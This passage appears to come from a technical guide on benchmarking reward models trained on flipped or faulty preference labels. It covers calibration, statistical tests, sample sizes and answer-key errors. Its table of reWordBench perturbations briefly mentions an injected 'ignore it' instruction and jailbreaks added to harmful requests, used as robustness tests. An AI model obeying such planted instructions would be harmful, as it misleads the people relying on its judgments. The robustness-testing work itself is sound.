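| The true shares | 100% | 0 | 0.51 | 0 |
| 0.53, 0.59, 0.68, 0.77 | 100% | 0.013 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
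| 0.74 every time | 100% | 0.023 | 0.58 | 0 |
| 0.50 every time | 50% | 0.079 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 0.99 every time | 100% | 0.087 | 1.22 | 0.25 |

The second row shows an ideal learner trained on 20% flips. The fourth shows a model that has learned nothing yet scores perfectly on calibration error. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) warns that binned measures can give a good score to a model that always predicts the average. Calibration error also depends on how the builder draws the bins, and with 240 pairs some bins will be nearly empty.

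Log loss and squared error reveal the fourth model's weakness, but both rank the last model below it, even though the last model always picks the better response and is only overconfident. Log loss is also sensitive to single errors. Assigning a probability of 0.001 to the better response in one clear-cut pair would raise the average over 240 pairs by about 0.03, which is most of the difference between the first two rows. The lowest possible value of both scores also depends on how divided people are. Here it is 0.51 for log loss, and a Brier score against single votes could not fall below 0.17 on average.

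Rescaling the margins distinguishes a model with the wrong confidence from one with the wrong ranking. *WildReward* (2026), which trains reward models on real conversations with users, converts each margin into a confidence with σ(a × margin + b) and then reports a calibration error below 3%. Fitting a and b can hide margins that were all too large or too small, so a builder should report the error before and after rescaling. For the ideal learner in the second row, doubling every margin lowers the squared error from 0.013 to less than 0.001, because flipped labels had lowered its confidence and had almost no other effect.

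Swapping the two responses must give the opposite result, so b should be zero here and only a needs fitting. The builder can fit a on the 400 tuning pairs, using their true probabilities instead of the faulty labels. This fit is only for diagnosing the finished model, and no method under test should have access to the result.

### Why calibration improved as labels got worse

Shen and colleagues trained Llama2-7B-chat on UltraFeedback and measured its calibration on RewardBench. The calibration error was 0.183 when the model was trained on the original labels and 0.086 when 30% of them were reversed. Taken at face value, these results mean that wrong labels made the model's probabilities more trustworthy.

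Flipping labels narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy because the original model was overconfident. Suppose it gave its favoured response an average probability of 0.90 and was right 72% of the time, a gap of 0.18. Flips introduce an opposite error by pulling all probabilities towards 0.5, long before they change many rankings. If the average falls to 0.78 and accuracy only to 70%, the gap shrinks to 0.08.

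A model that started with accurate probabilities would show the reverse. In the table above, 20% flips raise the ideal learner's calibration error from 0 to 0.10. As the flip rate approaches 50%, every prediction approaches 0.5, so the error approaches zero however well calibrated the model was before. Shen and colleagues point out that always predicting the average label gives an error of zero. A curve of calibration error against the flip rate can therefore fall, rise or do both, and its direction doesn't show whether the flipped labels harmed the model.

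### Confident mistakes

Reward models do the most damage in reinforcement learning when they give very high rewards to bad responses. One way to look for these errors is to measure the margin on wrongly ranked pairs. *Beyond Binary Preferences* did this on RewardBench with clean ratings. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model made 433 errors with an average margin of 3.8 reward points, while the paper's own model made 282 with an average margin of 0.5.

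Fewer errors are a real improvement, but the smaller average margin on wrong pairs may not be. Dividing all of the ordinary model's rewards by eight would shrink that margin just as much without changing any rankings. A better measure is the average margin on wrong pairs divided by the average margin on correct pairs, which cancels the scale.

*RewardUQ* uses several estimates of each reward instead. It gives every response an interval around its average reward, with a width that depends on how far the estimates spread, and calls a ranking confident if the two intervals don't overlap. The confident-false rate is then

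confident-false rate = number of pairs ranked wrongly with separate intervals / n

The five seeds of each run can supply the estimates. An interval around the margin is better than one around each reward, because one model can score every response two points higher than another does and still rank them the same way. In *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, the rewards of accepted responses had median variances of 3.8 to 5.1, far higher than those of the margins. Separate intervals would overlap on many pairs that all ten models ranked the same way.

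Random flips shouldn't produce many confident mistakes. In Wu's experiment, the share of test pairs that DeBERTa ranked correctly with high confidence fell from 39% to almost nothing at 50% flips, while the share ranked wrongly with high confidence (the confident-false rate) didn't rise. Hidden facts should produce confident mistakes, because every seed learns the same wrong rule. Agreement between seeds can't reveal a mistake they all share, so the confident-false rate is only useful where the builder knows the right answer.

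### Reliance on length and format

Wu measured 13 surface features of the test responses, such as length, punctuation and list items, and correlated them with the rewards. The Pearson correlation between length and reward was 0.16 without added label flips, 0.22 at both 10% and 20% flips, and 0.29 at 30%. At 50% it fell to 0.15, but the rank-based Spearman correlation was 0.39.

Wu attributes the drop in Pearson correlation at 50% label noise to rewards bunching near zero. That can't be the whole explanation, because multiplying all rewards by a small positive number leaves the correlation unchanged. A few extreme rewards or a curved relationship would lower the correlation while leaving the rank order largely intact. A builder who used only the Pearson figure would have concluded that the model trained on pure noise relied on length no more than the model trained on clean labels.

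A correlation with length isn't proof of a shortcut either, because longer responses are sometimes better. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, in *SEAL*, use the term "feature imprint" for the mark that such features leave on a reward model, and single out the features that express desired values. The balanced design of the running example makes the separation simpler. The better response is longer in 120 test pairs and shorter in the other 120, so quality can't explain a difference between the two halves:

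length gap = accuracy where the better response is longer − accuracy where it is shorter

The gap is 100 points for a scorer that uses only length and near zero for one that does not use length. The same calculation works for headings and bullet points.

Average accuracy can hide opposite changes on easy and hard pairs, as results from *Beyond Binary Preferences* show. The better response has the more elaborate style in RM-Bench's easy pairs, and the worse response has it in the hard pairs. Trained on clean ratings, the model scored 86.2% on the easy pairs and 41.8% on the hard ones. Trained with half of the ratings replaced by random ones, it scored 88.6% and 34.6%. The overall average fell by only 2.5 points, but the gap grew from 44 to 54 points. The gap was only 36 points when 75% of the ratings were replaced, and the paper reports one training run per condition, so the trend needs repeating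 with more seeds.

Both measures can only detect shortcuts that use features someone has measured. In the hidden-facts condition, for example, a model that ignores the facts can have a length gap of zero. All its errors fall on the 48 test pairs in which only one response is factually correct, so accuracy on those pairs needs to be reported separately.

### A score sheet for the running example

The builder fills in one sheet for each method and injected condition, with the baseline model's results in an adjacent column. Probability scores and margins come from the additional run, and the other rows apply to every run. For the two-group condition, the soft labels are 0.60 on contested pairs and 1 on agreed pairs.

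The table shows the patterns to look for when 20% of the labels are flipped. A robust model recovers both the ranking and the strength of people's preferences. A timid model keeps the ranking but gives probabilities too close to 0.5, as would an ideal learner trained with the plain loss. The last column describes a model that has learned a shortcut.

| Measure | Robust | Timid | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
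| Accuracy at each level of closeness | Near baseline | Near baseline | Lower wherever the shortcut and quality conflict |
| Choices changed | About the same as between clean seeds | About the same as between clean seeds | Well above that, mostly in one group of pairs |
| Mean margin | Near baseline | About 47% of baseline | Anything, even above baseline |
| Squared error | Near baseline | About 0.013 higher | High |
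| Squared error after rescaling | Near baseline | Near baseline | Still high |
| Calibration error | Low | About 0.10 | Sometimes low |
| Confident-false rate | Near baseline | Near or below baseline | Higher |
| Length gap | Near zero | Near zero | Large, if the shortcut is length |
| Accuracy on the 48 fact-dependent pairs | Near baseline | Near baseline | Near zero, if the model ignores the facts |
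| Average points in best-of-16 | Near 15 | Near 15 | About 11, if the model ignores the facts |

These values assume that the baseline has learned the task almost perfectly, and 4,000 pairs may be too few for that. A model can also match none of the columns. If its margin falls far below 47% of baseline, rescaling doesn't help, and the new errors are scattered over all kinds of pairs, then the model is brittle in the ordinary sense, because the flips have destroyed part of what it could have learned. The damage should show first at the one-point lead.

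## How many pairs are needed, and how to test differences

A reward model that gets 180 of the running example's 240 test pairs right has an accuracy of 75%. Another 240 pairs written to the same plan would give a slightly different figure, and the standard error measures how much it would typically vary:

standard error = √[p(1 − p) / n] = √(0.75 × 0.25 / 240) = 2.8 points

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, which here is 5.5 points, so it runs from 69.5% to 80.5%. The true uncertainty is slightly smaller because the test core always has 60 pairs at each level of closeness. If the model scores 55, 65, 85 and 95% at the four levels, using the average of p(1 − p) over the levels to compute the standard error gives a margin of 5.1 points.

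### Why the usual interval fails on small sets

This interval relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent results roughly follow a bell curve. The approximation is poor when there are few results and accuracy is near 100%. A model that gets 57 of the 60 clearest pairs right scores 95% plus or minus 5.5 points, so the interval runs past 100%. If it gets all 60 right, the standard error is zero and the interval has no width, even though the model could still make mistakes on new pairs.

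The Wilson interval avoids both problems. It contains every true accuracy that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed one, and it calculates the standard error from the true accuracy instead of the observed one:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

For 57 correct out of 60 this gives 86% to 98%, and for 60 out of 60 it gives 94% to 100%.

In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated how often such intervals contain the true accuracy. They drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0 and 100%, and for each one generated 200 sets of results with 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. Even with 100 questions, the normal 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the results, also contained it too rarely. Wilson intervals did well at every size, as did Bayesian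 intervals that start by treating all accuracies as equally likely. The Bayesian interval is the middle 95% of a beta distribution with parameters 1 + correct answers and 1 + wrong answers. For 57 correct answers out of 60, it is also 86% to 98%.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend either of these two for a single accuracy, and decline to name a sample size above which normal intervals become safe. Their average includes true accuracies near 0 and 100%, where normal intervals do worst. At 75% on 240 pairs, the Wilson interval is 69.2% to 80.1%, so the choice of interval hardly matters for the overall score. It matters more for the separate levels of closeness and the 48 fact-dependent pairs, where a model may score close to 0 or 100%.

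### Comparing two models on the same pairs

Suppose the baseline model gets 180 of 240 test pairs right and a model trained on faulty labels gets 168, a loss of 5 percentage points. If each model were tested on a separate set of 240 pairs, the 95% interval for the loss would be 5 points plus or minus 8, which includes zero.

But both models rank the same pairs, and the pairs that both get right or both get wrong don't help to decide which model is better. McNemar's test, a standard test from the 1940s, uses only the others. Let b be the number of pairs that only the baseline gets right, and c the number that only the other model gets right. If the two models are equally accurate, each of these pairs is equally likely to count towards b or c, like the toss of a coin. The test statistic is

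z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

and the difference is significant at the 5% level if z is above 1.96 or below −1.96. When b + c is small, the analyst should calculate the coin-toss probability exactly.

In the example, b − c is 12. If b is 18 and c is 6, the exact p-value is 0.023. If b is 36 and c is 24, it is above 0.15. The two accuracies are the same in both cases, so a table of accuracies isn't enough to run the test. Published benchmark results should include each model's result on every pair.

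Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends paired comparison in general and gives a version for scores that aren't simply right or wrong:

standard error of the difference = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B)

Here r is the correlation between the two models' scores on the same questions. The error shrinks as r rises, which happens when the same questions tend to be hard for both models.

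Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found across many pairs of language models that, on most tests, the paired difference between two models has about the same standard error as one model's accuracy. At 75% accuracy on 240 pairs, that gives an interval of 5.5 points either way for the difference, compared with 7.7 for separate test sets. Models that differ only in their training labels can make more similar choices, which narrows the interval. If 11.3% of choices change, as in Wu's experiment with 10% of labels flipped, the interval is about 4.3 points either way.

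### How many pairs a loss requires

The power of a test is the probability that it detects a real effect of a given size. For 80% power and a two-sided test at the 5% level, Miller's sample-size formula becomes

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (d − δ²) / δ²

where δ is the loss in accuracy and d is the decision change rate. For a shift in margins, the analyst subtracts one model's margin from the other's on each pair. The mean of these differences divided by their standard deviation is the standardised shift e, and the number of pairs needed is (1.96 + 0.84)² / e². The table applies both formulas to the effects that Wu measured in DeBERTa.

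| Effect | Labels flipped | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy falls by 0.9 points and 11% of choices change | 10% | About 10,900 |
| Accuracy falls by 4.5 points and 20% of choices change | 30% | About 780 |
| Margins shift by 0.36 standard deviations | 10% | About 61 |

These numbers are based on the assumptions that the pairs are independent, that a few extreme pairs don't dominate the differences in margin, and that the effect will be as large in a new experiment as in Wu's. They also apply to two particular trained models, so they don't account for variation between training seeds.

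By the same formula, even Wu's 8,552 test pairs give only about a 70% chance of detecting the 0.9-point fall with one model per condition. This fits Wu's results, where McNemar's test on single models reliably detected the damage only at 20% flips or more, and detecting it at 10% required a test that used all five seeds.

With the running example's 240 pairs, the smallest loss a builder can detect with 80% power is about 6 points if 11% of choices change, and about 8 points if 20% change. Within a single level of closeness, which has 60 pairs, the loss must be larger. An exact McNemar test on 60 pairs can't reach the 5% level unless at least six pairs change, and if only six do, they must all change in the same direction, which means a loss of 10 points. Miller works through an example in which detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions, and suggests that new tests have at least 1,000.

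Only 61 pairs are needed in the last row, but a margin shift can be easy to detect without being harmful. For example, multiplying all of a model's rewards by 0.99 shrinks every margin by 1% and changes no rankings. The mean shift is tiny, but its standard deviation is proportionally small, so the standardised shift is the same as if every margin had halved. It equals the mean of the original margins divided by their standard deviation, a ratio that was probably about 0.45 in Wu's baseline model. At that ratio, roughly 40 pairs would be enough to detect this harmless change.

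The standardised shift is a poor measure of severity for the same reason. In Wu's experiments it was 0.36 at 10% flips, 0.42 at 20%, 0.44 at 30% and 0.45 at 50%, while the accuracy loss grew from 0.9 to 17.4 points.

### Several versions of one prompt

A cheap way to get more test pairs is to write five variants of each prompt, which turns 240 pairs into 1,200. But a model that misjudges one variant will often misjudge the others. If every prompt has m variants and the results on any two of them have correlation ρ, the n pairs are worth only

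effective number of pairs = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

With five variants and a correlation of 0.5, the 1,200 pairs count as 400 independent pairs. More variants would help very little, since even an unlimited number would count as only 480. Copying RM-Bench's nine comparisons per prompt would give a builder 2,160 comparisons, which would count as 432 at the same correlation.

MGSM consists of 250 mathematics questions, each in ten languages. When Miller allowed for this grouping, the standard error was 1.88 times as large as the usual formula gives, so the 2,500 items carried about as much information as 700 independent ones. On DROP, which asks many questions about each passage, the standard error was three times as large as the usual formula gives.

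The simplest remedy is to average the results within each prompt and treat the 240 averages as the data. To compare two models, the analyst averages their paired differences within each prompt. If the prompts have different numbers of variants, the analyst can use Miller's clustered standard error. It adds the products of all pairs of deviations within a prompt to the usual variance, so related errors widen the interval. However, in simulations by Bowyer and colleagues with up to 100 questions, intervals based on clustered standard errors were still too narrow. Only a Bayesian model that included the grouping had the right coverage, so it is the better choice for a level with 60 prompts.

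### Test pairs, label draws and training seeds

The measured loss also depends on chance in the training, because flipping a different random 800 labels or starting from a different seed would give a different model. Wang separates data noise, which comes from the choice of questions, from prediction noise, which makes results vary on the same question and can include training seeds. Repeating the training with new seeds doesn't measure data noise. In one of Wang's examples, one model always gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and another always gets 52. The second model leads every time on those questions, but its lead could easily disappear on 100 new ones.

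Suppose a builder measures the loss on I test pairs, draws the flipped labels L times, and trains with S seeds on each draw. For each run, the builder also trains a baseline model with the same seed. The variance of the average loss is approximately

V_pairs/I + V_labels/L + V_seeds/(L × S) + V_rest/(I × L × S)

V_pairs measures how much the average loss differs between test pairs. V_labels and V_seeds measure how much the overall loss differs between label draws and between seeds. V_rest covers run-to-run changes on individual pairs.

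For a given number of runs, the variance is lowest when every run has its own label draw and its own seed. Five draws with one seed each divide V_labels by five, whereas running five seeds on one draw doesn't reduce it. New draws take no extra work when a program flips the labels. A pilot experiment to find out where the variation comes from needs several seeds on each draw. With three draws and three seeds on each, the spread within a draw shows the effect of the seeds, and any spread between the draws' averages beyond what the seeds would produce comes from the labels.

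The remaining choice is between more runs and more test pairs. In an invented example, a test pair costs $10 to write and check, training a noisy model and its baseline costs $40, and the budget for one injected condition is $2,600. V_pairs and V_rest are both 0.10, which corresponds to about 20% of choices changing in each run. Label draws and seeds each shift the overall loss by a standard deviation of one percentage point, so V_labels and V_seeds are both 0.0001.

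| Runs, each with a new label draw and seed | Test pairs | Standard error of the loss, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 256 | 3.1 |
| 5 | 240 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 220 | 2.3 |
| 20 | 180 | 2.4 |
| 40 | 100 | 3.2 |

Going from one run to five cuts the error by a quarter and means only 16 fewer test pairs. Beyond ten runs, the builder would do better to buy more pairs. The best split between runs and pairs depends on the real costs and variances, but the error changes little between five and 20 runs, so rough estimates from a pilot are good enough.

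To compare training methods, the builder should give every method the same label draws and seeds, so that part of this variation cancels out. The analyst should also average each test pair's results over the runs before calculating an interval. Five runs on 240 pairs produce 1,200 verdicts, but these are not independent, just as results on the five variants of a prompt are not. An interval for the average over possible runs must also include the variation between runs. If that variation dominates and there are only five runs, the interval should extend 2.78 standard errors on each side of the average instead of 1.96, because five runs give a poor estimate of how much runs vary.

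Repeated answers can also make smaller differences detectable, but only for models whose output varies between runs. In Miller's example with 198 questions, taking ten answers per question from each model instead of one lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. An ordinary reward model gives the same text the same score every time, so repeating the test doesn't help. A generative reward model such as PaTaRM may judge the same response differently each time, so averaging several judgements makes its scores more stable.

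### Testing many conditions at once

*Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test for whether rewording a prompt or response makes a reward model less confident in the right answer. A benchmark of bad labels can use the same test to compare two models on the same text, instead of one model on two versions of a text.

1. For each test pair, the program calculates the baseline's probability for the better response, σ(margin), and subtracts the noisy model's probability.
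2. It divides the mean of these differences by their standard error to get the observed statistic t.
3. It gives every difference a random sign, plus or minus, and recalculates t. If the faulty labels had no effect, swapping the two models' results on a pair would make no difference, so each sign would be equally likely.
4. It repeats the third step B times and counts the number of times c that the new t is at least as large as the observed one.
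5. The p-value is (c + 1) / (B + 1). Adding one stops the program from reporting a p-value of zero just because it tried too few sign patterns.

Suppose there are only five pairs, and the probabilities fall by 0.10, 0.08, 0.05, 0.03 and −0.02. Five differences have 32 possible sign patterns. Only the actual pattern and the one with all signs positive give a mean at least as large as the observed one, so trying every pattern once gives a p-value of 2/32, or about 0.06. If the test set contains several variants of a prompt, the program should flip the signs of their differences together.

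The test doesn't assume that the differences follow a bell curve, which Zang and colleagues consider essential because the differences in their data were often skewed. They report that its p-values closely tracked those of the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which also doesn't make that assumption, but sometimes had no correlation with those of an ordinary t-test. The lack of correlation is odd because, with many pairs, a t-test and a permutation test based on the same t statistic usually give similar p-values, unless one looks for changes in both directions and the other only for a fall.

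Reward Auditor reports a problem only if the p-value is low and the effect size exceeds a chosen limit. The effect size is again the mean difference divided by its standard deviation, so it can be large even when the change is trivial, as in the example of rewards multiplied by 0.99. A builder should therefore set the limit in plain units, such as a fall of 0.05 in the average probability.

Zang and colleagues have evidence that their effect size can matter in practice. They used ten reward models to train language models with and without reworded inputs. The larger the reward model's effect size, the worse the language model trained on reworded inputs did against its counterpart, with a rank correlation of −0.88. The change in accuracy had a correlation of only −0.26 with the same outcome. But they chose five reward models with low risk and five with high risk, which tends to exaggerate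 a correlation. They also didn't test faulty labels.

Running many tests also makes false alarms likely. Zang and colleagues tested 26 reward models under ten conditions. If none of the conditions had any effect, 260 tests at the 5% level would still produce about 13 false alarms. In the running example, six training methods, four injected conditions and four levels of closeness make 96 tests.

The usual remedy is the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the false discovery rate, meaning the expected share of false alarms among the reported effects. The analyst sorts the L p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most αk/L, and reports the first k effects. Take ten tests with α = 0.05 and these p-values:

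0.001, 0.004, 0.012, 0.018, 0.035, 0.040, 0.20, 0.40, 0.60, 0.90

The fourth p-value, 0.018, is below its limit of 0.020, but the fifth and all later ones are above theirs. The analyst reports four effects, although six have p-values below 0.05.

Reward Auditor uses a version that accounts for groups of tests. For each test, it estimates the probability w that there is no effect, and replaces the limit with αk/(Lw). In the example, suppose that w is 0.5 for the tests with p-values of 0.035 and 0.040, because half of the tests in their group probably have real effects, and that w is 1 for the rest. At k = 6, the limit is 0.06 for those two tests and 0.03 for the others. Six p-values now meet their limits, so the analyst reports all six.

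Zang and colleagues state a theorem that this version still controls the false discovery rate. In practice the result depends on the weights, and if w is too low for a group, there are more false alarms. A small benchmark has few tests per group to estimate w from, so the ordinary procedure is safer. It is also sensible to choose one main comparison before training, such as the loss of two methods under uniform flips, and test it separately at the 5% level.

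### Choosing pairs on which models disagree

When people have to judge the test pairs, it is wasteful to pay for pairs that every model ranks the same way. Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, look for the opposite kind. Their method, PMDC, first rescales each reward model's scores so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. For two models A and B and two responses y₁ and y₂ to the same prompt, it then calculates

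discrepancy = |[A(y₁) − A(y₂)] − [B(y₁) − B(y₂)]|

For every two reward models, the program selects the ten response pairs on which they differ most. A judge picks the better response in each pair, and a reward model wins if it agrees with the judge and the other doesn't. A Bradley-Terry model then uses the wins to rank the reward models.

The researchers compared ten reward models on 1,000 prompts with five responses each. Judging every pair of responses would have taken 10,000 judgements, whereas PMDC needed 450, ten for each of the 45 pairs of models. The language model Claude Sonnet 4 made the judgements, and it matched the majority vote of three researchers on 94.5% of 200 sampled pairs. The ranking stayed nearly the same over five repetitions with new prompts and responses, while rankings from the same number of randomly chosen pairs varied much more. PMDC's advantage shrinks as more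 models are compared, since 20 models form 190 pairs and need 1,900 judgements.

A model's score on pairs where two models disagree does not estimate its accuracy on ordinary pairs. When two models prefer different responses, exactly one of them agrees with the judge, so their average score on those pairs is 50% however good they are. The ten agreement rates that Luo, Cao and colleagues report range from 24.9% to 91.6% and average 49.9%. Suppose that model A is right on 96% of ordinary pairs and model B on 94%, and that they disagree on 4%. That 4% must split into 3% where A is right and 1% where B is right, so on the disagreements alone A scores 75% and B scores 25%, a gap of 50 points instead of 2.

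Picking the largest discrepancies also distorts the comparison. If model A gives one response an extremely low score, rescaling squeezes A's other scores together, and most of its differences become small. The selected pairs are then mainly those where B's scores differ most, which may be the pairs B is most likely to rank correctly. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B came last, although its family led the RewardBench 2 table in 2025. The researchers take this reversal as a sign that fixed benchmarks can overstate robustness, but the selection rule may have contributed to it.

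A builder can keep most of the saving and avoid the distortion by checking all the disagreements, or a random sample of them, instead of only the largest. McNemar's test uses only the pairs on which the models disagree. To detect the 0.9-point loss from the power table, a builder could have both models rank 10,900 unchecked pairs. The models would disagree on about 1,230, and people would need to judge only those. The loss in accuracy is then (b − c)/10,900, the same as if people had judged every pair.

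## Checking that the benchmark measures what it claims

A test with thousands of pairs can give precise scores and still measure the wrong thing. RewardBench, the 2024 predecessor of RewardBench 2, includes math problems in which every correct solution puts its final answer in a box and every wrong one puts it under the heading "Answer". A scorer that looked only for the box would get all of these problems right.

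### Clues in the format and wording

In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) swapped the two formats and left the mathematics unchanged. The accuracy of Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 fell from 95% to 73%, the largest drop among the ten models they tested. The other nine ranged from a one-point gain to a 19-point fall, and the average fall was about 10 points. The box therefore explains some, but not most, of the models' correct choices.

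*Beyond Binary Preferences* reports that a model trained on entirely random ratings did better than chance on RewardBench's reasoning questions, which include the mathematics problems. The box may also explain this result. Such a model may happen to give higher scores to answers with boxes, which would raise its accuracy, or to answers with headings, which would push it below chance.

reWordBench applies 28 changes of this kind to RewardBench. Nine use fixed templates, ten imitate everyday noise such as typos and machine translation, and nine target code, mathematics or safety. Seven of the ten models give each response a score and three compare the two responses as language models. All came from the top of the RewardBench leaderboard in December 2024.

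| Change | Effect on accuracy across the ten models |
|---|---|
| Ten quotation marks on each side of every text | From a 4-point gain to a 2-point fall |
| Typos from neighbouring keys in 30% of words | From a 6-point gain to a 17-point fall |
| The correct response pasted above the prompt, with an instruction to ignore it | Falls of 3 to 43 points |
| The comment "bad" after every line of both programs | From a 22-point gain to a 20-point fall |
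| "Bad" after each line of the correct program, "good" after each line of the wrong one | Falls of 35 to 86 points |

Paraphrasing the prompt and both responses lowered most models' accuracy by 8 to 16 points. The scoring model with the highest original accuracy lost first place after 18 of the 28 changes.

Some of the drops are hard to interpret because the change may alter the task. One change encodes the prompt by shifting every letter two places, but in the printed example the model is told that the shift is 13 places. Four others add a jailbreak to a harmful request, and one of these cut a generative model's accuracy from 91% to 8%. This drop is a failure only if refusing is still the better response to the altered prompt, which the researchers assume.

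A builder can use rewording as a control on the test core by having a language model rewrite all 480 responses. People then check that each response still has its intended attributes and that the lengths are still balanced. The builder measures the damage from each fault on both versions. Suppose the baseline scores 90% on the original version and 84% on the reworded one, while a model trained on faulty labels scores 84% on the original. If the faulty-label model drops to 78% on the reworded version, the fault lowers accuracy by six points on both. If it stays at 84%, the baseline's lead depended on the original wording, so the six-point loss isn't a reliable measure of the damage from the labels.

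Another check is to test how well a classifier can tell good responses from bad ones using only style. In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) had the language model Gemini-3-Flash answer 2,830 questions twice, once to meet a particular user's needs and once to avoid meeting them. They trained simple classifiers to tell the two kinds of answer apart. One used only the frequencies of 150 function words, such as "the" and "of", and the other used five features, including length and punctuation. The classifiers were right 61% to 65% of the time, which the researchers take as evidence that there is no useful stylistic shortcut.

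However, the classifiers scored 65% on the arts and entertainment questions, higher than 14 of the 22 reward models. This shows that the responses contain a stylistic clue to their labels. It doesn't prove that the reward models used that clue, because the classifiers had learned from labelled responses in the same benchmark and most of the reward models had not.

In the running example, the builder can train a style-only classifier on the 4,000 pairs with error-free labels and test it on the test core. It should score about 50%, and a score above 56% suggests that style gives a clue to which response is preferred. False claims are the most likely source of such clues. When Malik and colleagues built their factuality questions, reward models were worse at detecting natural errors than errors that a language model had made on instruction. A writer told to include a mistake may phrase it oddly.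 Giving the writer a data sheet with altered figures and asking for a correct answer is safer, because the writer then has no reason to treat the false claim differently.

### A wrong answer key

The running example's answers come from a formula, but an answer is still wrong if a text lacks an attribute that the builder intended it to have. If a share k of the answers is wrong, and the mistakes are unrelated to the model under test, then

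measured accuracy = k + (1 − 2k) × true accuracy

| True accuracy | Measured with 5% wrong answers | With 10% | With 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 59% | 58% | 55% |
| 80% | 77% | 74% | 65% |
| 95% | 90.5% | 86% | 72.5% |
| 100% | 95% | 90% | 75% |

If a fraction k of the answers in the key are wrong, a perfect model can't score above 1 − k. If a model scores clearly above that limit, either the key has fewer mistakes than the builder thought or the model makes some of the same mistakes. Wrong answers in the key also make a given loss harder to detect, because the number of test pairs needed grows by a factor of about 1 / (1 − 2k)², which is 1.6 with 10% wrong answers and 4 with 25%.

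A low overall error rate can hide a high one at a single level of closeness. Twelve wrong answers are only 5% of the test core, but if all twelve are in pairs with a one-point lead, a fifth of that level's answers are wrong, and any real loss there appears 40% smaller than it is.

To audit the answer key, the builder gives the texts and the data sheets to readers who don't know the intended attributes. They mark which of the four attributes each response has, and a program recalculates the points. Mistakes about the facts matter most, because correct facts are worth 8 points and one mistake can reverse the answer at every lead except 15 points. A mistake about whether a response names an alternative can at most turn a one-point lead into a tie.

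Readers can check all 480 responses in the test core, but a larger benchmark needs a random sample. Finding no mistakes in 100 sampled pairs is still consistent with an error rate of 3% or 4%, and finding five is consistent with anything from 2% to 11%. Every pair that all the strong models get wrong is also worth checking, because the benchmark's own wrong answers are concentrated there. But this second check misses pairs on which a model agrees with a wrong answer, so correcting only the mistakes it finds raises the models' scores too much. The estimate of k should come from the random sample alone.

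A cheaper method is to use two judges and discard the items on which they disagree. For their factuality questions, Malik and colleagues had GPT-4o label the responses and Claude Sonnet 3.7 pick the most accurate response in each set of four. They dropped the roughly 30% of items on which the two models disagreed. This removes mistakes that only one judge makes. But if both judges make the same mistake on 5% of the original items, those items stay in and make up about 7% of what remains after 30% is discarded.

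People's labels can also conflict. *CHEEMS* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) collected five responses to each of 2,492 prompts for a Chinese benchmark. Annotators ranked the responses in five overlapping groups of three, which covered all ten pairs, five of them twice. A program then looks for cycles in these preferences, treats all the responses in a cycle as tied, and repeats the search until no cycles remain. About 71% of the possible pairs ended up with a winner. This method avoids guessing which label in a cycle was wrong, but a single mistaken label can tie three responses of very different quality.

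### Answers from a related language model

*CHEEMS* also tested whether a language model could have supplied the labels. It had GPT-4o label the same prompts and responses, then compared the human and GPT-4o labels with the results of best-of-32 selection by 26 reward models. The human labels predicted those results better on both Chinese and English tasks, even though GPT-4o judged the selected responses on two of the three tasks, which should have favoured its own labels.

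When the team tested GPT-4o as a judge, it agreed with the human key on 64% of the pairs from public datasets and 73% of those from real users' requests. If the human key is right and GPT-4o's mistakes are unrelated to those of the two models being compared, using GPT-4o's choices as the answer key would shrink the measured gap between the models to between 28% and 45% of its true size.

When a language model supplies a benchmark's answer key, the key may well share biases with the reward models being tested. Malik and colleagues had reward models rank responses from eight language models to 977 prompts. On average, reward models ranked text from their own base model, or from its family, slightly higher than other reward models did. An answer key from GPT-4o could therefore favour reward models trained on GPT-4o's labels, and one from a Llama model could favour reward models built on Llama.

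Personalized RewardBench may favour the model that wrote its responses. Gemini-3-Flash wrote all of them and was the most accurate of the 22 models in all three subject areas, leading Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 2 to 5 points. It may be the best judge, or it may more easily recognise how it carries out its own instructions. Testing the same models on pairs by another writer would show which explanation is right.

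In the running example, the formula provides the answers, and one language model writes both responses in each pair, so a reward model's general preference for that writer's style cancels out. If a language model also checks the attributes, it could favour some reward models, so it should come from a different family than the writer and the reward models. People can also label 200 random pairs. If switching from the machine's answers to the human ones lowers one reward model's accuracy much more than the others', the machine's answers probably favoured that model.

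### Leaked pairs and repeated tuning

A public test becomes less useful as its pairs end up in the training data of later language models and as developers keep whichever changes raise their scores. To avoid the first problem, Malik and colleagues took about 70% of their prompts from unpublished conversations and checked for overlap with 20 widely used tests.

Leading models scored at least 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on RewardBench. This drop doesn't prove that they had been tuned to the older test, because RewardBench 2 requires a model to rank the correct response above three wrong ones instead of one. A model that beats each wrong response 90% of the time would succeed on only 73% of prompts if the three results were independent. There is stronger evidence of tuning in how closely scores on the two tests matched. They matched less closely for other developers' models than for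 those Malik and colleagues trained, as we would expect if other developers had tuned their models to RewardBench.

Leaked test pairs can make bad labels look harmless. If the base model has already seen the answers, it may keep ranking those pairs correctly after training on faulty labels. The best protection is to use base models released before the test became public. If that isn't possible, the builder should compare how much the faulty labels lower accuracy on the published pairs and on new ones.

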